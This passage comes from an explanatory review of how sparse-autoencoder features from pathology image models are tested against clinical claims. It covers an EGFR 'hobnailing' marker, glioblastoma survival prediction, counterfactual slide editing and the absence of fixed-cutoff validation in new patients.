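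### The "hobnailing" marker for EGFR mutations

Some lung cancers have a mutation in the gene EGFR, which makes them candidates for drugs that block its protein. Kim and colleagues looked for the PICASSO features that most influenced a model's predictions of this mutation. Two of them activate on "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. Across 530 patients, their activations correlated with the mutation at 0.189 and 0.330, so even the stronger feature accounts for only 11% of the variation in mutation status.

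The feature may be tracking a growth pattern that pathologists already record. *Correlation of survival and EGFR mutation with predominant histologic subtype* reports the mutation in 12 of 17 tumours that grew mainly in small tufts (the micropapillary pattern) and in 27 of the other 85. Those counts give a correlation of 0.30, close to that of the stronger feature, although the patients were different. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Micropapillary*, also found the mutation more often in women and non-smokers. To show that hobnailing adds information, researchers would have to compare patients with the same growth pattern, sex and smoking history.

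This study is only an exploratory test of the molecular claim, and Kim and colleagues say that the marker needs validation in independent patients. Readers may also take the name to mean that the feature predicts response to EGFR drugs, which the study didn't test.

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) proposes candidate tissue patterns for 26 molecular classification tasks. Its method describes slides with a fixed list of 989 terms, so it isn't an SAE. On tasks with known answers, matching images to terms by similarity alone produced descriptions with an average F1 of 0.11, about the same as random terms (0.09). Explaining each slide with only a few terms raised the average to 0.50. The descriptions for the 26 tasks are still untested hypotheses.

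### Survival in glioblastoma

Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype*, studied 720 patients with this aggressive brain cancer from three German hospitals. Their model distinguished patients who died within 180 days from those who lived at least 360 days with an AUROC of 0.67. The researchers excluded patients whose survival fell in between, which made the task easier. After adjustment for known prognostic factors, the death rates of the two predicted groups differed by a factor of 1.47.

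This supports the outcome claim for the model as a whole. The SAE then sorted the tiles that most influenced the predictions into visual patterns, which three neuropathologists interpreted. A pattern's link to survival therefore depends on the model's scores. Redlich and colleagues suspect that some of the unexpected links come from surgery. For example, a larger operation might put more normal brain tissue on the slide and also lengthen the patient's life.

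### Counterfactual slides

A counterfactual slide is an edited image that shows what would have to change for a model to produce a different output. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to choose the edits and an image generator to draw them. It tested nine changes, such as normal to tumour, on 134 slides.

| Change | Tiles edited | Model's probability for the new class |
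|---|---|---|
| Normal colon to tumour | 6% | Nearly 1 |
| Gleason pattern 4 to 5 | 1% | Over 0.9 |
| Head-and-neck cancer without HPV (a virus) to cancer with it | 100% | About 0.7 |

The first result is consistent with a model that responds to the presence of tumour, since a small area of tumour is enough to produce the response. In 58 of 60 assessments, pathologists judged the edited image more typical of the intended class than the original. But they were judging appearance, and synthetic tissue has no HPV status to check. The study tests how a model responds to changes in tissue, not the tumour grade or molecular state of any patient.

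The results also can't be attributed to single features, because Qin and colleagues moved the whole set of activations towards a typical example. They did this because changing one feature at a time often produced images with visible faults or unintended changes.

Kim and colleagues simulated a treatment in a similar way. They increased ten features for lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in slides from 76 breast cancer patients, and a survival model then predicted lower risk. No patient received the treatment, so the result supports a claim about the survival model but doesn't test the claim about treatment response.

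### No feature with a fixed cut-off in new patients

None of these studies tested a single SAE feature, or a fixed set of named features, as a clinical marker in an independent group of patients with a cut-off chosen in advance. The Gleason study came closest, applying the grading network's thresholds unchanged to two outside datasets. But that network used all the features, and its output was compared with pathologists' grades rather than patients' later health. The named features were scored by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

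The stronger hobnailing feature would be a good candidate for such a test. Researchers could choose its cut-off using the existing 530 patients, then apply it unchanged at another hospital to patients whose tumours have the same growth pattern. If 50% of patients above the cut-off and 30% of those below it had the mutation, about 90 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If growth pattern explains the original correlation, the two rates should be about equal.
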